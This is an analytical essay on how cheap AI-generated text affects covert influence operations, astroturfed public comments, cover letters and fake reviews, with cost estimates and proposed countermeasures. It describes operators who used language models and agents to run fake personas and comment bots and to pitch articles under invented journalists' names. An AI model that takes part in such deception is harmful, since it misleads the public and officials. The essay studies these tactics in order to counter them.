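*Generative Propaganda* (Wack and colleagues, 2025) compares articles from a propaganda website with ties to the Russian state before and after it changed from human writing to AI. (Another paper of the same name covers hired influencers and content farms.) After adopting AI tools, the site published more articles on a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, people found the later articles about as persuasive as the earlier ones.

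So AI lowered the cost of each article without making it better or worse. Whether the site gained influence depends on how many people read the additional articles, which neither comparison measures. The site also chose when to switch to AI and may have been expanding in other ways at the same time, so AI may not have caused all of the growth.

Other operations combined human and AI labour. In May 2024 OpenAI described five covert operations that had used its models, none of which relied on AI text alone. An Israeli operation used them to write and edit articles and comments and to invent personas to post them. Nimmo, by then an investigator at OpenAI, told Michigan Public (2024) that AI raised the volume of posts and improved translations but did not help with distribution, which was the main difficulty.

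OpenAI identified Stoic, a political marketing company in Tel Aviv, as the firm behind the Israeli operation. The Jewish Chronicle relays a New York Times report that an Israeli ministry had allocated $2 million to hire Stoic for a campaign aimed at American lawmakers and the public, with hundreds of fake accounts posing as Americans. Israel denied it. If the report is right, the budget would have come to $2,000 per account even with a thousand accounts, at a time when an ordinary account sold for cents. Most of the money must have gone to staff, planning and profit, so cheaper text would not necessarily lower the client's price.

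A year later, The Hacker News reported that a commercial operator had used Anthropic's Claude to run more than 100 political personas on Facebook and X. The operator also used Claude to decide when the personas would comment on, like or share other people's posts, work that had previously required an employee.

### AI in every network

Meta found some use of generative AI in every covert network described in its *Adversarial Threat Report* (August 2026). Some networks used it for little more than profile photos, while others automated the production of text, images and video. Meta gives figures for a dozen networks it removed, mostly in the first half of 2026, and reports advertising spending for five of them. The follower counts in the table may include some followers twice, because Meta counts followers of Facebook Pages and Instagram accounts separately.

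| Where the network came from, and its audience | Fake accounts | Followers | Spending on ads | Ad spending per follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel; eight countries, including France and Britain | 1,259 | 280,500 | $100 | 0.04 cents |
| France and Spain, probably for Russians; France and Africa | 14 | 189,600 | $21,400 | 11 cents |
| Russia; Europe, the Middle East and Africa | 16 | 64,600 | $27,600 | 43 cents |
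| Russia; Hungary | 6 | 15,200 | $1,400 | 9 cents |
| Russia; mainly France | 15 | 400 | $6,400 | $16 |

The most and least popular networks both used AI, so AI does not explain the difference in their popularity, and neither does advertising. Many of the followers may be fake, since 280,500 followers would cost about €560 at the price the NATO centre paid for engagement in 2025.

The Israeli network is the most like the firm in the short-lets example of all the recorded operations. Meta believes it was for hire and probably worked for several clients. It ran 1,044 Instagram accounts and 215 Facebook accounts, some posing as local news outlets, religious organisations or activists. Others were automated and posted AI-written comments that were relevant to the main accounts' posts, to make those accounts look popular and spread their posts further. The main Instagram accounts had about 248,000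 followers. The network attacked candidates before France's municipal elections and published partisan material in Togo and Gabon. It also aimed a few of its bots at the New York mayoral race.

Meta does not estimate what the campaign cost. At the average prices of 2025, 0.8 euro cents for an Instagram account and 8.6 for a Facebook one, the removed accounts would have cost about €27. If 1,000 of them wrote ten comments a day for a month, hired writers would charge $132,000 for the 300,000 comments at Musser's average and $18,000 at Musser's lowest estimate. Even the lower amount is a lot to spend on local politics in Togo. Generating the comments with the cheapest models would cost about $21. Cheap text matters most for this type of campaign, because its operators bought almost no exposure and wrote in great volume.

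Two Russian networks faked opinion research. One posed as a research organisation. The other asked people leading, often emotional questions and advertised the answers as statistics. A councillor who distrusts comments and relies on polls instead would face the same problem with polls. This method depends little on language models, because biased questionnaires have always been cheap to produce.

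Doppelganger, a Russian campaign that Meta has tracked since 2022, comes close to a test of whether volume alone works. It produces large numbers of crude political ads without trying to build an audience, and Meta says its systems usually block them before anyone sees them. In late January 2026 the campaign stopped for more than a month. It resumed with the same method, but the organisations behind it were also setting up smaller campaigns with more varied material. Meta attributes the change to its own enforcement, which it has an interest in claiming, but an operator with years of experience in mass posting has still decided that the method isn't enough on its own.

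Operators also don't seem to be short of accounts. In the same report, Meta describes about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts, mass-produced in Pakistan, that it believes somebody was stockpiling for later use. Eleven of the dozen influence networks used fewer than 120 accounts each.

### Borrowing somebody else's audience

OpenAI rates operations on the Breakout Scale, which Nimmo devised in 2020. The scale runs from one, for posts that stay on one platform and spread no further, to six, for operations that provoke a policy change or a call for violence. Few of the operations OpenAI has caught rate above two, but its 2026 cases cover almost the whole range.

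| Operation, and when OpenAI disclosed it | Source of the material | How it reached people | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Chinese campaigns, June | ChatGPT comments and cartoons | Fake accounts, mostly on X | 1 |
| International Burke Institute, Russia, August | Mostly copied articles, with ChatGPT posts promoting them | Its own accounts and Telegram channels | Low 3 |
| Fake journalists, Iran, October | Articles written with ChatGPT's help | About a dozen small and medium-sized news outlets | 4 |
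| Fake think tank, Russia, October | Mostly local staff | News reports and official denials | 5 |

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two Chinese campaigns, one attacking American data centres and the other American tariffs. The operators of the data-centre campaign probably worked for a private technology company with provincial governments as clients. They generated comments in bulk and had ChatGPT write code to manage accounts on several platforms, but most of the posts drew little or no response.

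The Burke Institute presented itself as an expert community in Israel and published an index of national sovereignty that favoured Russia. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that 34 of the 36 articles it sampled from the institute were copies of work published elsewhere. One listed author did not know the site was using her name until Fortune (2026) called her, and some listed experts had died before the institute existed. The institute rejected the suggestion that it was illegitimate.

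A copied article is free and usually better than one a model would write, so cheap generation added little here beyond the promotional posts, which received few views. The institute's network on Meta's platforms, listed in the table above, spent $6,400 for about 400 followers. The same operators' Telegram channels did better, with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October, covers the other two. The Iranian operators invented at least seven journalists and used ChatGPT to write and pitch long articles, mostly about the war between the United States and Iran. Outlets published or syndicated almost 100 of them, although Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, notes that many drew few comments or reactions. OpenAI thinks the campaign looked like the work of a commercial firm. Here AI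 did help with distribution, because the operators could reach the outlets' readers by writing prose that an editor would accept. Linvill told NPR in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) that an Iranian operation would have struggled much more with this a few years ago. Fluent English is now easier to produce, so it is weaker evidence that a correspondent is real. However, not every post had to get past an editor, since one persona used a section of the American site Daily Kos where anyone can publish without review.

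The Russian operation, which OpenAI calls Dark Clark, used the most human labour and had the most effect. Its operators ran a think tank for Latin America, the Social Research Center, and hired local staff who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. These employees interviewed experts and wrote most of the think tank's original material. AI-generated fakes were a minority of the work. In one fake audio clip, an employee of Bolivia's state water company seemed to say that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz, which the government denied. The operators also claimed to have posed as a Peruvian education authority and tricked schools into holding events about a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. A Peruvian outlet confirmed one such event. After a Polish news report about it, a Polish member of the European Parliament proposed an entry ban for the nationalist's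 admirers.

OpenAI concluded that the campaigns that planted stories in established media reached more people than those that used fake accounts. This result comes partly from the scale used to rate the campaigns, because a campaign can reach category four only by getting into mainstream media, and a single politician's response can raise it to category five. The scale records where a story spread, so it doesn't measure changes in opinion or distinguish a denial that followed widespread alarm from one issued by an overcautious press office.

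The Russian staff used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors, and the Chinese operators also drafted work reports with it. Some of the Russian reports took credit for events that the operators had nothing to do with, which is a reasonable strategy when the client can't measure an operation's effect. If others do the same, AI may be raising the reported success of influence operations faster than their actual success.

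### Accounts run by agents

Until 2026, operators mostly used AI within campaigns that people ran. In September of that year, the New York Times described campaigns that US officials considered among the first in which agents built on Chinese models handled every stage, according to the Jerusalem Post (2026). The investigators traced the campaigns to state-backed groups in China and Iran and to two private Israeli firms. These groups and firms all used open models, which anyone can download and modify.

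One of the firms was IntelEye, based in Tel Aviv and founded by former employees of the spyware maker NSO Group. According to the investigation, it used the Chinese model DeepSeek to run about 1,000 fake accounts that posted about the coming Israeli election, some for Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and some against. Its co-founder Maor Sellek denied that IntelEye runs influence campaigns and called the project defensive research into how people could misuse poorly protected models. Posting on both sides would fit a test, but also an attempt to inflame the argument or demonstrate the firm's product.

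According to Sellek, IntelEye bought 10,000 accounts, but only about 1,000 of them worked. At average 2025 prices, the 10,000 accounts would have cost about €80 if all were on Instagram and €860 if all were on Facebook. Each working account would then have cost between 8 and 86 cents, which is ten times the list price but still very little. Sellek added that the agents, which left comments to boost engagement, were not very successful.

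Meta wrote in August that it had not yet seen criminals or influence operators use agents extensively at scale. The two findings are compatible, because Meta's report covers mostly the first half of the year and a few thousand accounts on four platforms are hardly large scale by Meta's standards. Kyle Crichton of Georgetown University expects such campaigns to become more common, partly because agents blend in better than older bots.

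Other firms have been selling similar services, or trying to. SC Media describes leaked files from the Chinese company GoLaxy about a system that creates fake profiles, maps networks of people and pushes messages favourable to Beijing. GoLaxy calls the allegations misinformation. The American start-up Doublespeed uses AI accounts to advertise products, often without the required disclosure. According to Schneier's *AI Advertising Company Hacked*, a hacker who broke into its systems found that it ran at least hundreds of such accounts with more than 1,000 smartphones, a hardware expense that remains even when an operator can download a language model.

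### Fewer posts on X

Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop* reports that accounts on X pushing pro-Russian or pro-Chinese views while posing as someone else or posting automatically halved their posting between 2024 and 2026. The company, which sells analysis of foreign influence, trained software to find these accounts. Their number stayed between 5,000 and 11,000 for each country in all three years. If producing text is what limits these operations, they should have posted far more over this period, as the contest model would also predict.

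Operators seem to have used AI to improve their posts rather than to publish more of them. The share of original posts with images more than quadrupled among the pro-Russian accounts and doubled among the pro-Chinese ones. Pro-Russian accounts now post in a median of six languages, up from two. Most accounts gained little from these changes, since the typical one received one like, share or other response for every 3 to 50 posts.

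The exceptions are about 15 pro-Russian accounts a year that have tens of thousands of followers and get 17 to 22 responses per post. If each posts once, they collect about 300 responses in total, which ordinary accounts would need between 900 and 15,000 posts to match. Writing 15,000 posts with a cheap model costs about a dollar, so the price of text can't be what stops the operators from making up the difference in volume. More likely, they don't think a few hundred stray responses are worth the accounts they would lose. They need more accounts with an audience, and a model can't generate those on demand.

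Two Six Technologies' figures leave out accounts created to spread a single story and accounts that discuss only another country's politics. A swarm of agents hired for one election could fall into either group. The accounts in the sample also behave less like bots than they used to. Software that looks for automation may miss the ones that have improved most, so part of the measured fall could come from operators evading detection. The figures also cover only X, while the Israeli network that Meta removed had most of its accounts on Instagram.

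Even so, the halving is hard to reconcile with a general flood of posts. Two Six Technologies searched for accounts that behaved in a certain way, whichever network they belonged to, so its sample isn't limited to campaigns already exposed. On average, its software was right about 86% of the accounts it flagged and found 83% of those it should have. If established operators had posted many times as much once text cost nothing to produce, a sample like this would probably show it.

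### The operations nobody caught

Nearly everything else in the record comes from operations that failed to stay hidden. OpenAI can see only people who use its models, and it notes that China's strategy for such operations emphasises models that operators run themselves. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a short persuasive message doesn't need the best model, so a careful operator gives up little by avoiding a company that monitors its users. OpenAI's reports therefore cover the operators who didn't take that precaution. In Dark Clark, the staff helped to expose themselves by regularly having ChatGPT write their reports.

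Exposure doesn't necessarily end an operation. OpenAI (2025) banned accounts linked to Stop News, a Russian campaign that it had reported on a year earlier. The operators, possibly a marketing company, were also making videos with other companies' tools. A list of exposed operations therefore counts some people several times and misses others.

Two companies that searched for influence operations independently could estimate how many networks they had both missed by checking how often they found the same ones. The more their findings overlapped, the fewer networks would be left to find. Biologists use a similar method to estimate how many fish a lake holds, marking the fish in one catch and counting how many marked ones turn up in the next. But the companies share tips. Meta found the Burke Institute's accounts because OpenAI had told it about them, and an overlap that comes from a tip doesn't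 help estimate how many networks remain undetected.

The bias could make operations look either more or less effective than they are. Skilled operators are harder to catch, so the hidden operations may work better than the known ones. But operators who reach a large public attract fact-checkers and journalists, as Dark Clark did, while an operation that nobody reads can go unnoticed. After five weeks, platforms had removed about half of the accounts that delivered the NATO centre's purchases, which gives a rough idea of how often the crudest kind of manipulation is caught.

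### Campaigning half in the open

Some AI-made campaigning is open or only partly covert. In April 2026 Model Republic's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* described The Wire by Acutus, a news site whose "reporter" had emailed an advocacy group for comment on an AI bill in Tennessee. Model Republic alleges that the political operation OpenAI finances appears to be funding the site, through links to the consultancy Targeted Victory. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) connects the site to the public relations firm Novus and counts 94 articles, almost all supporting Novus's clients and their causes. The site ran for several months with almost no readers, which shows that producing articles does not guarantee exposure.

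Before the midterm elections in November, the New York Times identified hundreds of AI-generated influencers on TikTok, Instagram, Facebook and YouTube that posed as everyday supporters and delivered political messages. Alethea, a company that contributed to the investigation, calls them cheap to produce and hard to flag. Alethea gives no figures for how many people watched their videos. These accounts depend on the platforms to recommend their videos, as any new account does.

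## When letters, comments, reviews and applications become cheap

Before language models, officials, employers and shoppers judged strangers by writing that took effort. State senators read constituents' emails, regulators counted public comments, employers compared cover letters, and shoppers looked at reviews. If these signals lose their value once anyone can write them with little effort, the people who relied on them should be receiving more messages, trusting each one less and looking for other evidence.

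### Emails to legislators

In 2020, two years before ChatGPT, the Cornell political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner emailed more than 7,000 American state legislators about guns, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. They sent about 32,000 emails, according to The New Republic's *Here's What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians*. Undergraduates wrote half of them, and GPT-3, then OpenAI's best model, wrote the rest. Kreps and Kriner treated a reply as a sign that an office was taking a constituent's concern seriously.

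In their account for Brookings, they put the overall difference in reply rates at just 2%. On gun control and health the rates were virtually identical, and on education GPT-3's emails drew more replies than the students'.

None of the emails came from real constituents, because the students were also writing to order, so the experiment compared two kinds of fake email. It shows that a model far weaker than today's could replace a hired writer with almost no loss in replies, but not whether offices can tell fake emails from genuine ones. A reply is also weak evidence that an office gave the email any weight, because it can politely answer an email and then ignore it.

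Some legislators told the researchers that they spot fakes by checking for local detail, and a few represent districts so small that they can identify a fake by its unfamiliar name. A model given information about the district can supply local detail, but better writing won't help if the legislator doesn't recognize the sender's name.

### Eight and a half million comments

American agencies have to consider public comments when they write rules. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the principle that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake, including comments both for and against the repeal, according to the Washington Examiner's *Broadband companies paid for millions of fake anti-net neutrality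 comments to FCC*.

The largest documented buyer was Broadband for America, a coalition of internet providers and trade groups. Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021) gives the price as $4.2 million for 8.5 million fake comments, or about 49 cents each. That is close to the 44 cents that Musser estimated for a post by a hired Russian writer, but the coalition's money was meant to recruit real supporters. The coalition hired lead generators, firms that collect and sell people's contact details, to attract these supporters with gift cards and sweepstakes. Nearly all of the firms made up the responses instead, according to James's report, which Common Dreams (2021) quotes.

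A real person's agreement cost 49 cents. Faking one must have cost the firms far less, because they already had lists of names, which should have been the expensive part of a forged comment. At current prices, a cheap model would write 8.5 million comments for about $600. Using one would have saved the firms little, but it could have given every comment its own wording.

Three of the lead generators agreed to pay $4.4 million in penalties and surrendered profits, according to Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign*. This was slightly more than the whole campaign had cost, but the settlement came four years later, long after the FCC had repealed the rules. James found no evidence that the broadband companies had "direct knowledge of fraud", so they had broken no New York law, Fortune (2021) reported. Clients that buy comments through intermediaries can apparently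 avoid the penalties when those comments are fraudulent.

### Twenty thousand emails about water heaters

In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution around Los Angeles, rejected proposed fees for gas furnaces and water heaters by 7 votes to 5. Its agenda items usually attract a handful of comments, but this one drew more than 20,000 emails in opposition. They were sent through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" platform for grassroots campaigns. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation, quotes agency insiders who think the emails almost certainly influenced the vote.

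The jump fits the prediction that cheap messages will most change subjects that usually draw few of them. Twenty thousand emails is at least 4,000 times the usual number. But the district covers more than 17 million people, according to Canary Media, so even if all the emails were genuine, they would represent only about one resident in 850.

The number of genuine emails is unknown. The agency asked roughly 175 of the senders whether they had written them. Five answered, and three said they knew nothing about the emails. Even if those five were typical, the sample is so small that the share of senders who were unaware could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The five may not have been typical, since people who learn that someone used their name have an extra reason to answer.

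CiviClick's chief executive says the company contacted more than half a million people from its database. If so, about 4% agreed to send a message, a believable rate for a list of people who have joined campaigns before. Some of the emails may have come from residents who mildly disliked the fees and would never have written a letter on their own. It isn't clear what the AI did, and Matt Klink, the consultant behind the campaign, didn't say who paid or how much.

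The board faced other pressure besides the emails. Almost 40 local governments opposed the fees, as did many of the roughly 250 people who joined the meeting, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue. But one changed vote would have produced a tie, so even a small influence could have mattered.

Similar campaigns have appeared elsewhere. In North Carolina, county commissioners grew suspicious of CiviClick emails supporting a gas pipeline. In the San Francisco Bay Area, people told reporters they had never written the comments sent in their names to another air regulator. Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) reports that 22 state and local officials asked for an investigation of both California cases. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, had backed the Southern California fees, so it has an interest in discrediting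 the emails.

A British service called Objector scans planning applications for grounds to object and writes letters for neighbours who ask it to. A couple in Kent built it after spending, by their estimate, hundreds of hours on their own objection. The extra letters may burden planning officers as much as fake ones would, but a real neighbour requested each one.

### How the agencies responded

California state senator Christopher Cabaldon, a former mayor, told Planning Magazine in *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* that public participation relies on some effort to show that people care, and that AI can reduce that effort to zero. His argument is close to signalling theory. His bill on the subject, SB 1159, passed the state senate 38 to 0 and became law on September 30, according to GovBuddy (2026). It means an AI system doesn't count as a "person" under California's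 open-meeting and public-records laws.

This would not obviously have helped the air district. The emails arrived under people's names, so the district could set one aside only by showing that the named person hadn't sent it, and when it tried to check, it got five replies. Detecting AI-written text doesn't settle the question either, because a resident can use a chatbot to express a view they sincerely hold. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026), an analysis written while the bill was still under debate, notes that such help may matter most to people with disabilities. Two civil liberties groups objected that the bill put up barriers to participation without doing much about fraud.

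The air district has talked about requiring proof that a human is behind each submission. Kelly Hickler, a planner who advises on public consultation, told Planning Magazine that asking for more information can discourage honest people from commenting, partly because they fear it will leak. People who can't easily attend meetings, such as carers, shift workers and disabled residents, would lose the most if this happened, because online commenting gave them a way to take part.

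### Cover letters

These cases don't show how much less weight officials now give to one more letter. Economists have measured this change for employers using data from Freelancer.com, where people bid for small jobs with a price and a short letter. The site records which letters employers opened, whom they hired and how the job went.

Galdin and Silbert studied 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024. They had a language model score letters from 0 to 18, mostly for how closely they addressed the job. A letter got no credit for tailoring if it was nearly a copy of another by the same worker. The average score was 5.2 before ChatGPT's release. After the job site introduced its own AI writing tool in April 2023, letters written with the tool averaged 11.9.

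Before ChatGPT, a letter one standard deviation better than another helped an applicant as much as lowering their bid by $25.67, when bids averaged about $149. By 2024, the same advantage was equivalent to a cut of $14.85. Because scores had also become more spread out, the value of each additional point fell further, by almost two-thirds.

The employers were right to care less about the letters. Before 2022, better letters predicted that the worker would finish the job with a five-star rating, but afterwards they no longer did. Time spent on the application still did, but employers can't see it, and among letters written with the site's tool, those that took longer scored lower. Even when better letters were a useful signal, workers took only about a minute and a half on average to read the advertisement and apply, which was enough to distinguish those who made an effort from those who didn't.

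Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, looked more closely at the launch of the tool, using 5.8 million applications from eight months of 2023. Only workers with certain paid memberships could use it, so Cui and colleagues estimated its effect on the letters by comparing these workers with others before and after the launch. They scored each letter by the keywords it shared with the job advertisement. The tool helped the weakest writers most, as Vaccari's model assumes.

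The tool's effect on employers is harder to isolate because every employer received letters from both groups, so there were no unaffected employers to compare them with. Both studies instead compare employers' behavior before and after the launch, and GPT-4, which came out a month before the tool, may explain some of the change. Still, the timing is consistent with an effect from the tool, because tailoring became a much weaker predictor of whether an employer would contact an applicant in the first month after the launch. Over the whole period, that link fell by 52%, and tailoring stopped predicting job offers.

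Employers gave 70% less weight to tailoring in letters written with the tool, and 36% less in letters written without it. Some workers who didn't use the tool may have used ChatGPT instead, but the others got less credit for work they had done themselves.

Employers relied more on applicants' records. Cui and colleagues found that reputation on the site, which reflects past jobs and reviews, became 22% more important in deciding whom to contact. In Galdin and Silbert's data, the price cut equivalent to a one-standard-deviation better reputation rose from about $28 to $46.

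This favours established workers over newcomers, and it may be a poor substitute for the letter. Galdin and Silbert estimate that what employers can see of a worker apart from the letter, including reputation, accounts for only about 3% of the differences in ability, which is why the most able workers lose so much in their simulation. These workers also tend to need slightly higher pay, so they do badly when employers choose on price, and average wages fall by 5%.

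Cui and colleagues found no such damage. Employers filled and completed about the same share of jobs after the launch, and wages held steady. The two results are compatible because the simulation removes letters entirely, while real employers still gave them some weight. A weaker worker can also finish a job, just less well. Their data also cover only five months after the launch, which may be too short for wages to move.

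Hiring is only an analogy for public opinion, because a councillor counts letters instead of choosing among their writers. AI improves a real freelancer's letter, but it can also write to a council on behalf of a resident who doesn't exist. Freelancer.com ties each letter to an account with a history and limits free members to six applications a month and members who pay $8.95 to a hundred, whereas nobody limits letters to a council. An employer who chooses badly also loses money and finds out within days or weeks. The speed of adjustment on Freelancer.com is therefore probably about the fastest one could expect from officials, not a forecast of how quickly they will adjust.

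### Reviews that come with a purchase

Fake reviews on Amazon are a contrast because the text was never what made them expensive. For *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2021, published in *Marketing Science* in 2022), He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio sent research assistants into private Facebook groups where sellers recruit reviewers. In 2020 there were about 23 such groups on a typical day, each with some 16,000 members and 568 requests.

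The reviewer buys the product, so Amazon marks the five-star review as a verified purchase, and the seller then refunds the money. About 15% of the products also came with a bonus, which averaged $6.24. If a product sells for $25 and costs $15 to make, one fake review costs the seller about $19.40 under the formula from He and colleagues: the $15 plus about $4.40 in taxes and fees.

A language model can write the review but can't buy the product, so it would save this seller nothing, or at most part of a bonus. It could be more useful to people who post reviews in bulk without buying anything, because on a site that accepts reviews from anyone, they need only an account and some text. Amazon's filters were more likely to catch bots and low-paid foreign workers with limited English, and a model can fix the English.

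A fake review costs $19.40, far more than the $2.22 that kept the count reliable in the letters example, yet sellers bought them in large numbers. Each extra sale earns this seller $8, so the review pays for itself if it brings in three more customers. A similar product that costs $20 to make earns only $3 a sale and would need nine. Fake reviews therefore pay off more easily for the product that is cheaper to make, which is often the worse one, whereas Spence's condition requires them to pay off more easily for the better one.

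He and colleagues found that average ratings on Amazon rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars after sellers began recruiting fake reviewers, then fell back within two to four weeks. To test whether the fake reviews raised sales, they used a short period when Amazon deleted reviews en masse. Products whose sellers had bought reviews just before the deletions got no boost, so they served as a control group. Sales rose significantly for products that kept their fake reviews. Once sellers stopped buying reviews, the share of one-star reviews rose, especially for new products, apparently because many buyers felt cheated.

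Amazon eventually deleted about half of these products' reviews, but it took more than 100 days on average. The median recruiting campaign lasted six days.

### Who noticed, and when

The table sets the cases side by side. Reaction times can't be compared exactly, because some are measured and others come from news reports.

| Case | Cost of one message to the buyer | Reaction | What the receiver used instead |
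|---|---|---|---|
| Emails to legislators, 2020 | not measured | almost as many replies to GPT-3 as to people | nothing observed |
| Net neutrality comments, 2017 | 49 cents | findings four years later, after the repeal | nothing observed |
| Southern California emails, 2025 | not public | staff suspicious, checks inconclusive | tried asking the senders |
| Cover letters, 2023 | next to nothing | within a month | past record |
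| Amazon reviews, 2019–20 | about $19 for a $25 product | deletion after more than 100 days | proof of purchase, which sellers got round |

The theory's prediction that volume would rise held up where anyone can write in, as the air district's emails show. On Freelancer.com, applications per job rose from 29 to 63, although this was partly because many more people were applying. The predictions that each message would carry less weight and that readers would look for harder evidence held up only for employers. Nobody seems to have repeated Kreps and Kriner's experiment since ChatGPT made legislators wary. If legislators' offices now answered fewer of both the human-written and the AI-written emails, that would be the best available sign that they discount them all.

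The prediction about speed needs changing. Employers on the site adjusted within a month, and most of them hire for a single job, so learning from past hires, as in Spence's model, can't explain the change. Cui and colleagues suggest that employers had heard about AI or noticed an unusual number of polished letters. Employers who had hired on the site before cut the weight they gave tailoring by 51%, and newcomers cut it by 28%, so knowing what letters used to look like probably helped. An official who has read comments for twenty years has the same advantage.

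Officials may have less reason to use it. The models assume a receiver who wants to know the truth, as an employer spending their own money does. According to Fortune, internal documents from the net neutrality campaign described the aim as giving the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. The campaign's backers seem to have assumed that he wanted to repeal the rules anyway and needed something to point to. For an official in that position, a fake comment is as useful as a real one until somebody exposes it, and cheaper text makes more comments available.

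## Ways of making fake influence expensive again

Text won't become expensive again, so making influence more expensive to fake means raising some other cost. Operators still need accounts, platforms still remove some of them, and a few governments now fine people who supply the equipment or buy the fakes. All of these measures also burden honest users, so it matters how much more they burden forgers.

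### What one comment costs

Suppose an account costs 10 cents, the average price of verifying one in Britain, and makes 1,000 comments before the platform removes it. Each comment then costs 0.01 cents for the account and 0.007 cents for the text, or 0.017 cents in all. In general,

**cost per comment = (account + proof of identity) ÷ comments before removal + text**

The platform could remove accounts faster, or it could demand a proof of identity that costs the operator $5 per account.

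| | 1,000 comments before removal | 10 comments before removal |
|---|---|---|
| 10-cent account | 0.017 cents | 1 cent |
| 10-cent account with a $5 proof of identity | 0.52 cents | 51 cents |

Either measure alone leaves the cost at about a cent or less, roughly what clients already pay for a comment. Together they raise it 3,000-fold, above Musser's 44 cents for a post by a hired writer. They reinforce each other because an operator who loses accounts a hundred times as fast has to buy identities a hundred times as often.

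The same calculation shows when a legislator could trust the mail again. In the letters example, a party with $200 at stake needs 90 fake letters, each under a different name. If each name costs $5.10, the cost per letter depends on how many issues the party can use a name for before somebody notices.

| Issues per name | Cost of a fake letter | How often the party fakes when the issue doesn't matter | Legislator's belief that the issue matters, after 100 letters |
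|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5.10 | never | 100% |
| 2 | $2.55 | never | 100% |
| 3 | $1.70 | 31% of the time | 76% |
| 4 | $1.28 | 74% of the time | 57% |
| 5 | $1.02 | always | 50% |

A $5 identity protects the count completely if each name can be used on only two issues, but not at all if it can be used on five. An office can't ignore everyone who writes a third time, because some real residents write about many issues.

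If everyone has to buy the same $5 proof, honest users also pay more per comment than forgers. A resident who comments once pays $5, while a forger whose accounts each last for 1,000 comments pays half a cent per comment. A good measure would be nearly free for a real resident and cost $5 only for someone who needs ninety names.

### Removal as a tax

Removing an account raises the cost of each comment, because the operator has fewer comments over which to spread the account's price. Judging by the NATO centre's purchases, platforms now remove, within five weeks, about half of the accounts that deliver bought engagement. But an operator who expects to lose an account next month can post all its comments this week, and five weeks is too slow if the council votes on Tuesday. Limiting how much a new account may post would help. With a limit of ten comments a day, an account that lasts 35 days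 can make at most 350 comments, and one that lasts a day can make at most ten.

Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, note that operators who lose their accounts can try again, but usually only after extra work, such as taking over more accounts or finding a new way to disguise their IP address. If they change nothing, the same detection methods may catch them again. Some of this work takes about as much effort for ten accounts as for ten thousand, so it burdens small operators most.

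Platforms that remove fake accounts also remove some real ones by mistake. Suppose a platform has a million real accounts and 10,000 fake ones, and it removes every account its software flags. If the software flags 90% of the fakes and 1% of the real accounts, the platform removes 9,000 fakes and 10,000 real accounts. The operator of the fakes loses 10 cents per account, while a real person may lose years of posts and contacts. Removing accounts after ten comments instead of 1,000 would probably lead to more mistakes, because the platform would have much less evidence about each account.

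### Phone numbers

Rules on SIM cards raise costs for the vendors who sell verifications. The University of Cambridge team behind the price index argues that such rules could discourage online manipulation. Photo ID checks help explain the high prices in Japan and Australia.

Britain has instead banned possessing or supplying SIM farms without good reason. These devices can use five or more SIM cards at once or in turn. The British government said that criminals use them to send scam texts and create verified social media accounts in bulk, according to The Star's *UK to ban 'sim farms' used by scammers* (2025). Jackson's *Vodafone UK and NCA help police smash criminal SIM farm networks* (2026) reported in early November that the ban had taken effect. The penalty is an unlimited fine in England and Wales and up to £5,000 in Scotland and Northern Ireland. Owners have to prove they have a good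 reason, such as tracking freight or running public transport.

The SIM farm itself is a small part of the cost of verifying an account. The Home Office's *Crime and Policing Bill 2025* (2025), an assessment of the ban's likely effects, found a 16-slot SIM farm on sale for £1,135.20. If a vendor put a new card in every slot each day for a year, the machine would handle 5,840 cards at about 19p each. If each card verified accounts on ten platforms, the machine would add about 2p to the cost of each verification. Doubling the machine's price would add another 2p. Fining one vendor in ten £5,000 each year would add less than a penny on average.

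The ban would cost vendors more if the police often seized machines along with the cards in them. Jackson describes a new method that the mobile operator VodafoneThree developed with law enforcement to identify suspected SIM farms on its network. It contributed to eight arrests, the seizure of SIM farm equipment and the recovery of more than a million stolen card details. But investigators have also found SIM farms in ordinary homes, where they are easy to miss.

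It is too early to know whether the ban has raised the price of a British verification. The government introduced it to reduce fraud, and the Home Office doubts that it can separate the ban's effect on scam texts from the effects of other measures. It also found no reliable data on how many businesses use SIM farms legitimately, so nobody knows what the ban costs them. The effect on fake accounts may be easier to measure, because the Cambridge index records British prices every day.

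The ban covers physical SIM cards, though ministers can extend it to other technology. Vendors also sell verifications on virtual numbers, which business telecoms services supply by the thousand. These numbers are cheap, but they can often be identified from their records, and many platforms now block them. Anton Dek of the Cambridge team says this explains much of the difference between providers whose numbers usually work and those whose numbers usually fail. A ban on SIM farms therefore matters most on platforms that reject virtual numbers.

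Russia banned third parties from registering accounts, and by September 2025 vendors had suspended sales of verifications on Russian numbers. Vendors based in Russia still sell numbers from other countries. Such national rules mainly raise the price of one country's numbers, which could matter on WhatsApp and Telegram but would hardly matter on Facebook.

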